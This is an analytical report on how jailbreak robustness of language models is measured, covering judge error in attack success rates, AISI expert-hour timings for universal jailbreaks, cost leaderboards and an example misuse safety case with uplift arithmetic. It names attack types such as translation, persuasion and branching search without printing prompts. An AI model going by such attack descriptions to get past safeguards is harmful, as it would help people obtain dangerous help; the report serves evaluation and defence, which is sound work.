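The 2% in the illustration is fairly optimistic. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on two sets of responses. The best judge wrongly counted 5.8% of failures as successes on one set and 3.9% on the other. It would probably do better on a strong model's ordinary output, which is mostly plain refusals, whereas one of Mu's sets excluded refusals.

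Researchers in Munich and Montreal reached a harsher conclusion in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026). Using 6,642 human labels, they found that the four judges they tested were often close to random guessing on a balanced sample. The sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded the easy cases, so the result understates how well judges do overall. Accuracy also varied between models, which is more relevant to comparisons. For plain requests without a jailbreak, one judge's accuracy ranged from 45% on one model's responses to 58% on another's. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

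Judge error is a smaller worry where a program can check the outcome, as in Anthropic's browser test.

### How far the procedure can move a result

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much these choices matter. In a study published in October, they ran eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and scored the responses in three ways. The first counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used the model Qwen3 to grade how specific and convincing each response was.

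| Test | Refusal-phrase check | Trained classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation attack, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional-scenario attack, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion attack, three models | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unaltered requests to Llama 2, 1 response each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaltered requests to Llama 2, 100 responses each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

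The translation attack was the most successful of the eight by the first two methods and the least successful by the third. The researchers read one model's 50 final responses to it and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or helping. The classifier was not consistently milder than the Qwen3 judge, since it recorded no successes for the fictional-scenario attack, where Qwen3 recorded 56 out of 150.

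The number of attempts also mattered. On one model, a rewriting attack allowed up to 25 responses had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for the fictional-scenario attack, which was allowed one. When both were allowed at most five, the fictional-scenario attack had the higher rate, 66% to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

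The last two rows of the table combine both problems. Asking Llama 2 the same question 100 times raised the success rate from zero to between 50% and 100%, depending on the judge. One of the researchers read the responses informally and put the rate at about 42%. Some of the increase is real, because the model sometimes answers a request it usually refuses, and some comes from the judge having more chances to be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that mistakes 1% of failed attempts for successes would, over 50 independent attempts per goal, report success on 39.5% of goals even if no attack worked.

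The study is limited because the models are small, the team did not repeat the full experiment, and nobody has checked the Qwen3 judge against human labels in this setting. The reversals were also only between attacks, since Vicuna was the easiest model to break under all three scoring methods. The results are good evidence that procedure can determine which attack looks strongest, but they don't show that every ranking of models is unreliable.

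### The AI4I comparison of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5

A larger study of current models shows what the two conditions rule out in practice. In June 2026, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) published *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco used an open model to attack them, with 7,826 harmful goals in ten categories. A scoring model flagged possible successes, and Franco counted those that at least two of three other AI models confirmed.

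Franco (2026) later revised the study under the same title, added Fable 5.1 and replaced the panel with five judges, at least four of whom had to agree.

| Attack | Opus 4.8, June | Fable 5, June | Opus 4.8, revised | Fable 5, revised | Fable 5.1, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search | 11.51% | 6.10% | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Repeated refinement | 7.98% | 4.30% (partial) | 7.66% | 4.70% (partial) | – |
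| One-off persuasion | 3.67% | 0.54% | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |

The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is conceptually coherent in three of the four rows, because both models faced the same goals, attacker, budget and judges. In the fourth, repeated refinement, a software fault stopped the Fable 5 run after 27 of the 55 subcategories, while the Opus 4.8 run covered 38. The headline totals of 1,620 and 702 harmful responses include these uneven runs. Without them, the totals are 1,273 and 540, and the ratio hardly changes, from 2.31 to 2.36.

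Comparing attacks takes more care because their attempts are counted differently. Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively, and the table shows success rates against Opus 4.8 of 11.51% for adaptive attacks and 0.18% for static ones. But each branching search counts as one attempt, although it tries many prompts, while each of the six fixed disguises counts separately. The 85 successes with fixed disguises could have reached at most 85 of the 7,826 goals, or 1.1%. If a goal counts as reached when any disguise works, the gap is therefore closer to tenfold than sixtyfold. That still supports Franco's conclusion, at least for these disguises.

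Franco describes the exposure as worst where it matters most, citing a 27.6% success rate on child safety for Opus 4.8 against single digits in several other categories. This ranking is weak because the study doesn't show that the requests were equally difficult across categories. Comparing the two models within one category is sounder. In cybersecurity, for example, branching search succeeded in 11.4% of cases against Opus 4.8 and 0.4% against Fable 5.

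Franco also warns that with millions of interactions a day, rates of this size mean a steady stream of harmful output. But the rates apply to harmful goals under automated attack, not to ordinary interactions, and the study did not include the monitoring and filters of a deployed product. It shows that such outputs exist and are easy to find, but not how many of them users obtain.

The validity of the measurements is less certain. According to the revised study, one of the three original judges had confirmed 99–100% of everything it was given, so in practice an attack needed only one more vote. Using the same new panel for every model does not ensure that the panel's biases leave the gaps between models intact, although Franco argues that it does. The example of the two models with different refusals shows why. The panel also upheld only 15.5% of the first-stage scorer's flags for Opus 4.8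 under repeated refinement, but 71.8% for Fable 5.1 under persuasion. These shares depend partly on how often the attacks really worked, but they don't support the assumption that judges make equal errors everywhere. Agreement within the panel is only limited evidence that its verdicts are right, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

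Even so, judge error probably doesn't explain why Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally robust, the panel would have had to wrongly flag between five and six more failures in every hundred for Opus 4.8 than for Fable 5 to produce the June gap in branching search. Fable 5 also had the lowest rate of the three models whether Franco required one vote or all five. The size of its lead is much less certain, because Opus 4.8's combined rate for branching search and persuasion ranged from 1.7 to 2.5 times Fable 5's across those thresholds.

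Fable 5's lead depends largely on counting empty replies as failed attacks. Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91.0% of these attempts and Fable 5 in 56.1%. Among the attempts that drew a response, branching search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% and 9.7%. An attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, so the rates across all attempts are the right measure of how often the attack yields harmful text. They don't show that Fable 5 is harder to manipulate once it answers. The rates among answered attempts aren't a clean comparison either, because each model answered a different selection of prompts.

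The result for Fable 5.1 is the least certain. Its combined rate was 8.19%, against 2.72% for Fable 5, and Franco reads this as a loss of robustness in the newer model. But Franco tested Fable 5.1 with a newer attacker model and has not rerun Fable 5 against it, so the two rates come from different attackers. Franco acknowledges this and defends only the direction of the change, partly because Fable 5.1 looked safer on child safety under branching search, which a stronger attacker should not have caused. That is a fair point, but a persuasion attack has only one chance to word the request well, so its success may depend especially on the attacker's skill. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges must vote that an attack succeeded. Opus 4.8 does slightly worse if one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 does worse if three or more are needed.

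### Tracking one system under a fixed test

A developer might reply that none of this matters for internal use, because if the same test runs on every version of a model, its errors should stay the same and a falling rate should still mean progress. The formula for judge error partly supports this. If a judge always catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 2% of failed ones, the measured rate is wrong, but it moves in the right direction, by 0.88 percentage points for every point of real change.

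The argument fails if the new version changes how the test works. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a benchmark whose questions end up in the next model's training data. The score improves, but the test no longer measures what it used to. A new version might also write longer answers or refuse in a different style, which would change the judge's error rate. If the illustrative judge's rate of wrongly flagged failures fell from 2% to 1%, the result would look the same as a real drop of more than one percentage point in the attack success rate.

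A fixed test is still worth running because it takes few resources and a sudden rise in the attack success rate is a good reason to investigate. But before a developer credits a fall in the rate to better safeguards, people should label a sample of responses from both versions, and someone should attack the new version with methods that weren't in the old test. Opus 4.5's attack success rate rose from 0% to 78.6% when its attacker improved, which shows how much a fixed attacker can miss. Even a well-maintained fixed test supports only the claim that the model has improved on that test, not a comparison with a competitor's model or a statement about the absolute level of risk.

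### What a company would have to publish

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what a test measures and reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack. Nguyen and colleagues add a detailed list of records that another team would need to repeat the work. For a company's attack success rate to be comparable with anyone else's, it would have to publish at least:

- the definition of success, and whether the percentage counts attempts or goals
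- how it chose the harmful requests, which policy they would violate, and how often the unaltered requests succeed with the same number of tries
- the attacker's access, tools and stopping rule, with results for several numbers of attempts
- the exact model version, settings and safeguards, and how it counted empty replies
- the judge's version and instructions, with its error rates against human labels for each model and type of attack
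- how much the result varies when the whole test is repeated

Some of this would be dangerous to release in full, especially requests about weapons. A company could give those to an outside evaluator and publish the rest. The number of attempts is also an incomplete measure of effort, since a hundred automated prompts may take less work than one that an expert spent a week developing. The UK AI Security Institute instead counts hours of expert work.

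Chouldechova and colleagues don't apply these requirements to red-team tests that only aim to find examples of failure. A company can say "our testers found these three weaknesses and we fixed them" without relying on an attack success rate. But to claim that its model is twice as hard to jailbreak as a rival's, it needs to meet every requirement for both models.

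## The UK AI Security Institute's measure: hours of expert work to defeat a model's safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacker effort by timing how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of testing. The testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they attacked, but the time they needed for biological misuse requests rose about 40-fold between two leading models released six months apart.

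### What the clock measures

The testers are specialists who attack AI models as their regular work. They pose as attackers and try to get answers that the company's own policies forbid. They often work with the company, which then tries to fix what they find. Their access varies. For the GPT-5.6 models in mid-2026, OpenAI gave them information that real attackers don't have: its safety monitor's reasoning, the exact wording of its policies, and immediate feedback on how its classifiers had labelled a message.

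The measured time ends when a tester has a universal jailbreak that gets answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Accuracy matters because a jailbreak that gets past the refusals but makes the model much less competent is of little use to an attacker. OpenAI also checks how much jailbreaks reduce a model's ability. The best jailbreak from its automated search had almost no effect on the ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. With blocking turned off, the model completed 83.6% of a set of cybersecurity tasks normally and 83.0% under the jailbreak.

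A model whose safeguards experts can defeat quickly isn't necessarily dangerous. AISI warns that its compliance figures don't establish whether the information a model provides is correct or whether a novice could use it.

### The 40-fold rise

AISI's chart of the two biological tests identifies the systems only as Model A and Model B. Defeating Model A's safeguards took 10 minutes using a publicly known vulnerability, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Model B was released six months later. Defeating its safeguards took more than seven hours, about 42 times as long, and required a new, complex attack, which succeeded 89% of the time.

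On Model A, the tester found and applied an attack that someone else had developed, while on Model B the tester had to invent one. The ratio therefore compares the time needed to reuse an attack with the time needed to create one. If somebody published the attack on Model B, the next person might also need only minutes, at least until the company fixed the weakness.

Each model also had only one timed result, and search times depend on luck. Suppose every hour of searching has the same chance of success. A single result of seven hours would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average anywhere from about two hours to more than 270. The times for two models with equally strong safeguards would differ by a factor of 42 or more about 5% of the time. This calculation probably exaggerates the role of luck, because the 10-minute result came from a known attack, not a lucky search. The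 direction of the change is therefore well supported, but the figure of 40 is very imprecise.

AISI attributes the improvement to extra layers of defence, such as OpenAI's new safety training and Anthropic's classifiers, and to faster fixes for known jailbreaks. Greater capability seems to have contributed little. In data from a public attack competition, models' scores on a set of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be at least as hard to jailbreak as its predecessor.

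The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that "huge strides are being made" on safeguards. This fairly describes the change between Models A and B on biology but is generous to the industry as a whole. The same sentence acknowledged that every system tested remained vulnerable and that protection varied across companies. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, a blog post published alongside the full results, stated more bluntly that "this progress is not universal."

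### Variation by subject, company and access

The time needed to jailbreak a model can depend heavily on the subject of the request. The model that Davies described took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Times also differ between companies' models. Among the latest models from different providers, some took the testers about 30 minutes and others about five hours. This gap isn't just a result of testing different subjects, because AISI's report also shows a gap between two recent models on biological misuse alone.

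Biology gets more of the companies' effort, and it is also easier to defend than some other subjects because a safeguard can be strict without blocking many legitimate users. Coverage has gaps even within one subject, and AISI found malicious requests that some models answered without any jailbreak.

The gap between subjects is one reason why a model that looks robust in its system card can be broken in public within a day of release. Another is that one shocking answer is enough for a social media post, whereas AISI's testers need a method that works across many requests. A third is that far more people are searching. Suppose a jailbreak takes a skilled person 200 hours on average, again with the same chance of success in every hour. If 100 such people search independently, the first to find one will take two hours on average.

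A public break doesn't make the system card wrong unless the company used the biology result to describe the whole model as hard to jailbreak.

How people access a model also affects how long its safeguards take to defeat. Anyone who downloads an *open-weight* model, one whose weights the developer has published, can easily remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitor. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded. AISI's testers broke open-weight models much faster than well-defended closed models, and about as fast as weakly defended closed ones. Services that let customers train a closed model further can also create new weaknesses.

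### Figures from 2026

AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of its trends report, but its blog listed no second edition by 25 November 2026. Newer measurements come from OpenAI's system cards, which briefly describe the institute's tests. The cards for GPT-5.3-Codex in February and GPT-5.5 in April each give a figure in hours, while the GPT-5.6 card is less exact.

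| System | Subject | Expert time | Result of the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Biology | 10 minutes | 98% success |
| Model B | Biology | More than 7 hours | 89% success |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | About 10 hours | 77.8% success within 200 tries |
| GPT-5.5 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | Worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied |
| GPT-5.6 | Cybersecurity | Often "within hours", in every round | Little apparent loss of ability |

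The testers stopped at different points, so the fall from ten hours to six doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards got weaker. The jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex needed retries. If a request counts as successful when any of 200 tries works, a 77.8% rate could mean a success rate as low as 0.75% per try, using the earlier formula for independent attempts. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak covered every request and also worked in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent. It may have been a better jailbreak that took less time to find.

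The 2026 results add evidence from a second subject and show no sign of another 40-fold rise. OpenAI had been strengthening its cybersecurity safeguards with each release, but AISI's experts still needed only hours to defeat them. This comparison has its own bias, because the testers were also improving and had unusually good access to GPT-5.6.

The figures also describe versions that OpenAI later changed. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reports that the final setup blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak that outside red teams had found in its separate campaigns. That shows the fixes worked against known attacks, but the six-hour figure doesn't measure the released product, which might take about as long to break or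 much longer.

OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each specific jailbreak that AISI reported for GPT-5.6, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. It is useful for a system card to include that expectation, because a reader who saw only the list of repairs might think the problem was solved.

### Whose hours?

An hour of expert work isn't a standard unit, because experts vary. Before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had outside red teamers try to get past its safety monitor. A complete universal jailbreak had to work on all six test requests they were given. The red teamers spent 1,375 hours and found six complete jailbreaks, or about one per 229 hours. They also found 14 partial ones, which worked on at least four of the six requests.

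AISI's testers needed about 10 hours to find their jailbreak. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, since AISI's jailbreak, which worked on 77.8% of its requests, might not have counted as complete in the other campaign. The red teamers had also attacked the monitor in combination with earlier models. But OpenAI noticed that skill made a large difference. More skilled groups found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled groups reported none despite spending more time.

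OpenAI concluded that the results of its campaigns "demonstrate a high level of effort necessary to bypass this component". This is reasonable for the average participant but much less convincing for the best attackers, and the same system card gives AISI's figure of 10 hours a few paragraphs later. A company that published only the larger number would mislead readers without stating anything false.

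AISI's hours leave out the years its team spent learning to attack these systems. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop an attack like the one on Model B. Companies also give AISI special access, which makes its times shorter than they would be for an equally skilled outsider. Both are reasons to treat AISI's hours as a cautious estimate of the time it takes to *invent* a jailbreak.

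The hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak don't indicate how hard it is to use one. Once someone has found a jailbreak, they can share it or sell it to a criminal group, and the recipients need neither the hours nor the skill. For them, the relevant time is how long the jailbreak keeps working before the company discovers and blocks it, which AISI's measure doesn't include.

The institute also depends on companies for what it tests and when. A short testing period can end before anyone finds a jailbreak. The result should then be reported as, say, "none found in 20 hours", which isn't the same as a jailbreak that took 20 hours. So far this has mattered little, because the testers have always found a jailbreak. It will matter more as safeguards improve and more searches end without one.

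Automation weakens the measure further by replacing expert hours with computing. AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks in February 2026, and OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours (hours of computing on AI chips) in its own search for GPT-5.6. Labour and computing can be compared in money. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak a model into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks.

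AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing. The two results are compatible, because AISI had inside information and was attacking safeguards that OpenAI was still repairing. But they show that "held" means only that a model withstood FAR.AI's attacks under FAR.AI's conditions. The leaderboard is better for comparing companies because it tests their models under identical conditions, while AISI's tests are better for finding out what a very well-informed attacker could do.

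### Why longer may still be too short

Davies calls time-to-attack "a pretty rough metric" and would have been very happy, six months earlier, to hear that defeating a model's safeguards would take seven hours. But seven hours is less than a normal working day, and it is a 40-fold increase only because the starting point was 10 minutes. The same increase from one working day would have meant 40 working days, which might deter many more people.

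How long a safeguard needs to hold depends on the attacker. Someone acting on impulse may give up after an hour. A day's delay would matter little to a group that has spent months preparing a biological attack, unless the attempt also got its accounts banned or alerted the police. An attacker can also switch to another model. If another company's equally capable model can be broken in 30 minutes, a five-hour safeguard protects its developer's own product but does much less to prevent the attack.

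AISI argues for strong safeguards because they give defenders more time. The cost of building a model with any given ability has fallen quickly, so somebody will eventually offer a dangerous ability without good protection. Safeguards on the most capable and widely used models can delay the point at which that ability becomes cheap and easy to misuse. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of an ability and when malicious users can exploit it. Governments could use this time to prepare, and defenders could use the same models to strengthen their own systems. This is a sensible argument for making jailbreaks slower to find, even if nobody can prevent them. Deciding how many hours would be enough also requires estimates of how many people would try and how much harm the successful ones would do.

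OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex after deciding that the jailbreaks found in its universal-jailbreak campaign were no reason to hold the model back, and said it would fix them. It accepted that unknown universal jailbreaks might remain, but argued that they would be hard to find, that its monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. Ten hours of expert work is weak evidence that the remaining jailbreaks would be hard to find, so the decision depended heavily on monitoring and rapid response.

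### Effort and success rates in a release decision

The attacks succeeded at similar rates against Models A and B, 98% and 89%, so either model would answer most of the attacker's requests once the jailbreak was ready. The improvement is only in the time needed to prepare the jailbreak. For rare but very serious misuse, that time is a more useful measure than the success rate because it helps the company judge which attackers the safeguards might stop and whether it would have time to notice them.

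A success rate is more useful when the attack already exists and the attacker can easily repeat it, as with the email sent to a thousand inboxes. It is also better for checking a fix. OpenAI's automated search for GPT-5.6 found a jailbreak that initially succeeded on 10.0% of the cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on. After further changes, the same jailbreak succeeded on 0%.

Someone deciding whether to release GPT-5.6 could take the 0% as good evidence that this repair had worked. AISI's experts had found a jailbreak in every round, often within hours, and that was better evidence of how soon a new one might appear. OpenAI released the models with monitoring, account enforcement and a rapid response team in place, which makes sense only if the company expects someone to defeat the safeguards.

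## From attacker hours to estimated harm: an example safety case

To base a release decision on attacker hours, a company also has to estimate how many people would try to misuse the model, how long they would keep trying and how much harm the successful ones would do. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could combine these into one estimate. Researchers from AISI, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and other groups wrote it for a hypothetical developer, so it contains no results for a real model.

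The developer has to defend the claim that, with safeguards on, its AI assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected large-scale harm. *Expected* harm is an average weighted by probability. A yearly 1 in 100 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as 100 expected deaths a year, although in most years nobody would die. The example assumes that, after capability tests, the developer can no longer argue that the model is unable to contribute to such harm. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to that of a less capable model without safeguards.

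The procedure builds on the UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025. Under these principles, a developer:

1. states what its safeguards must prevent, and which attackers it has in mind
2. lists the safeguards it plans to use
3. gathers evidence that they work, partly through third parties
4. plans regular retesting
5. decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

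The fifth step is the hardest because nothing in the list specifies how much attacker effort is enough. Shah and colleagues pointed out the same gap in April 2025, and the example safety case, published a month later, proposes one way to close it. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, an AI Security Institute post introducing the work, calls it a concrete pathway, "though not the only pathway".

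### From testers' hours to an effort curve

First, experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the project, in the proportions a real attacker would need. The people who build the safeguards don't see the requests, so they can't tune the safeguards to them. If some requests are too dangerous to show a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones but must justify the swap, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the substitutes.

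The red team then tries to get the requests answered. Testers can reword or split up requests, start with the easiest, search the internet and buy jailbreaks. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). Each tester's results produce an *effort curve*, which relates the hours spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer pays testers for success and avoids hiring anyone with shares in the company, because they would gain from a release.

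The developer tests account bans separately, because repeated bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, testers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second red team measures how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

A worked example shows how the steps fit together. A few of its inputs come from Clymer and colleagues, who define an attempt as more than two weeks of work by a novice with less than $30,000 and say the novice benefits from at most three answered requests a day. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

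Suppose three testers spend 120 hours each and fulfil 30, 24 and 20 requests. That is 4, 5 and 6 hours per request, or 5 on average. They would have been banned once every 10 requests, and a new account takes 20 hours to obtain, so bans add another 2 hours per request. The total is 7 hours per request, or one working day.

The developer next combines the curves and extends them beyond what the testers did. Clymer and colleagues fit a smooth trend that preserves the differences between testers, but the example assumes 7 hours for every request. Without safeguards, a novice making three requests a day would need 30 days to make 90 requests. Evading the safeguards adds another 90 days, so the project takes 120 days, four times as long as it would without them.

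This extrapolation is risky because the longest project that matters in the example needs 360 requests, 12 times as many as the best tester fulfilled. If people get faster with practice, a linear extrapolation overstates the protection. Clymer and colleagues recommend continuous testing partly because extrapolation is difficult.

The shape of the curve can matter more than the time to the first success. Suppose a novice finds a universal jailbreak in 7 hours, about as long as AISI's experts needed for Model B, and it keeps working. Finding it adds only a day to a project of several months, so the safeguards provide almost no protection. If the developer instead finds and disables each jailbreak within a day, the safeguards provide useful protection, because the novice needs another 7 hours for every three requests and the project takes twice as long.

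The hypothetical developer retrains its model and classifiers against newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. During the test, it also does so after every three fulfilled requests, because a novice can act on only three answers a day. Without this extra retraining, a tester could use one jailbreak to get through the whole set of requests in an afternoon.

### From the effort curve to expected harm

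Clymer and colleagues call the next part the *uplift model*. Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (a), the average damage from a successful attempt (D), how long attackers persist before giving up, and the probability p(t) that someone who has worked for time t succeeds. The expected harm per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) describes how persistence varies among attackers. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

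The developer calculates R for three situations: no assistant, an assistant without safeguards and an assistant with safeguards. Experts estimate the success curve for the first, and for the second they also use the results of capability tests. The third curve is the second one slowed down by the safeguards. If a novice makes Q requests a day and evading safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

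p_with(r/Q + E(r)) = p_without(r/Q)

In the example, Q is 3 and E(r) is r days, so four months of work with safeguards in the way gives the same chance of success as one month without them. The uplift is the harm with the safeguarded assistant minus the harm with no assistant. (The published formula for harm with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected model, apparently by mistake.)

Suppose there are 10 attempts a year and a successful attempt kills 10,000 people on average. The table gives illustrative chances of success for three groups of attackers.

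| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | No assistant | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 4 months | 18% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 16 months | 2% | 1% | 10% | 4% |
| Average chance of success | | 0.038% | 1.32% | 0.17% |
| Expected deaths per year | | 38 | 1,320 | 170 |

With safeguards, the one-month group has no chance because its work amounts to about a week with the unprotected model, and the uplift model assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks.

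The uplift is 170 − 38 = 132 expected deaths a year with safeguards and 1,320 − 38 = 1,282 without them. If T were 200, the company could release the assistant with safeguards but not without them.

### Changing the estimates

The decision is sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure well.

| Change to the example | Uplift with safeguards |
|---|---|
| None | 132 |
| 20 attempts a year instead of 10 | 264 |
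| 5% of attackers persist for 16 months instead of 2%, and 77% for one month | 222 |
| Both changes | 444 |

Uplift rises in proportion to the number of attempts, so the assistant exceeds the threshold T at about 15 attempts a year. The effect of persistence is less obvious, but moving just 3 in every 100 attackers from the least to the most persistent group is also enough to exceed T.

Safeguards that work by slowing attackers down stop the impatient ones first, so persistent attackers account for a larger share of the remaining risk. The 2% who keep going for 16 months account for 14% of the uplift without safeguards and 45% with them. A company that relies on such safeguards therefore needs a good estimate of how many attackers are unusually determined, and these are probably the hardest attackers to study.

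The formula can also give a negative uplift. If each request took 35 hours of evasion instead of 7, the project would be 16 times as long, and expected harm would be 10 deaths a year with the assistant and 38 without it. According to the formula, the assistant would save 28 lives a year by wasting attackers' time. This happens because the formula assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long evasion takes, when a sensible attacker would give up on the assistant and work without it. A cautious developer should count negative uplift as zero.

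### After release

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below T. Because new jailbreaks may turn up after release, it keeps testing. Its testers can spend months searching for jailbreaks, look for them online, and buy them on black markets with a novice's budget. If the developer predicts from these tests that risk will exceed T, it strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within one month.

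The estimate must therefore cover the risk a month ahead as well as today's risk. To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working altogether. In their example, risk climbs as attackers use the jailbreak and exceeds T after three months, so a developer that responds within one month would have time to spare.

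The delay exists because attackers still have to finish their projects. In the worked example, someone four months into an attempt has made as much progress as they would have made in one month with an unprotected model. If a jailbreak then becomes public, another three months of work would give them a 4% chance of success, which would have taken 16 months in total without the jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days. They leave such fast threats as an open question. The method therefore suits a biological project that takes months much better than a cyberattack that takes a few hours.

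### Objections and replies

Much of the evidence in the safety case is expert judgement. The safety case offers no other support for the claim that the requests are representative, for the assumptions and inputs of the uplift model, or for the assumptions of the simulation. Large-scale attacks by lone novices are so rare that experts have few cases to learn from.

The damage figure alone could greatly change the estimated harm. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers a case where AI raises the share of people with science degrees who could make a virus as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, and also helps them plan an attack. It estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Using that number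 instead of 10,000 in the worked example would raise the uplift from 132 deaths a year to more than 18,000.

Better experiments could replace some of the guesses. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that safety research should focus on measuring uplift, which requires a comparison group without the model. Red-team reports rarely include one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial with such a group, in which participants spent two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%. But every plan in the Claude group contained critical failures, and a plan's score after two days is very different from the probability that a real attempt succeeds after several months. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to infer from these results how useful Claude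 would be to an attacker over a whole project.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* questioned whether multiplying such estimates together is better than asking experts how much damage they expect, partly because the number of attacks could soar if they became very profitable. The uplift model has a similar weakness because it uses the same number of attempts with or without the assistant. If releasing the assistant doubled the attempts in the worked example from 10 to 20, the uplift would be 340 − 38 = 302 deaths a year, not 132.

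Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. They suggest making cautious assumptions, but warn that too much caution produces false alarms and burdens companies unnecessarily. Their argument is a reasonable defence of using the model to find out which inputs matter, but a weaker defence of a release decision that depends on whether the estimate is 132 or 222.

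The argument also covers only novices, based on the claim that the assistant can't add serious risk except by helping them. If that claim is wrong, the total is too low. Recent evidence makes the restriction harder to defend. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, the biological cases involved scientific researchers. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, so they don't show how common such users are. But a trained scientist may need fewer answers than a novice, and the safeguards would then delay them less. A developer would need a separate model for that group, with its own success curve.

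The uplift model treats attempts as independent, but a published jailbreak helps every attacker at once. Correlation alone would only make successes more likely to happen together, but the jailbreak also raises their average number because attackers no longer have to spend time on evasion. In the worked example, uplift would rise from 132 towards 1,282 deaths a year if the developer did nothing.

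Clymer and colleagues answer this with the simulation and the one-month rule. However, the simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't affect how many people make attempts, and publicity could well attract more. The rule also works only if the developer notices the jailbreak. The hypothetical developer pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls to what a novice could afford, but it might still miss one that a small group shares privately.

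### Who sets T

Clymer and colleagues leave T blank. The developer is supposed to convert the levels in its own safety framework, usually descriptions such as "high risk", into numbers. In other industries, a regulator often sets the numbers. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

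AI companies have mostly described their safeguard requirements in words rather than numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and found no numerical threshold for safeguards in Anthropic's rules for ASL-3, the company's enhanced level of protection.

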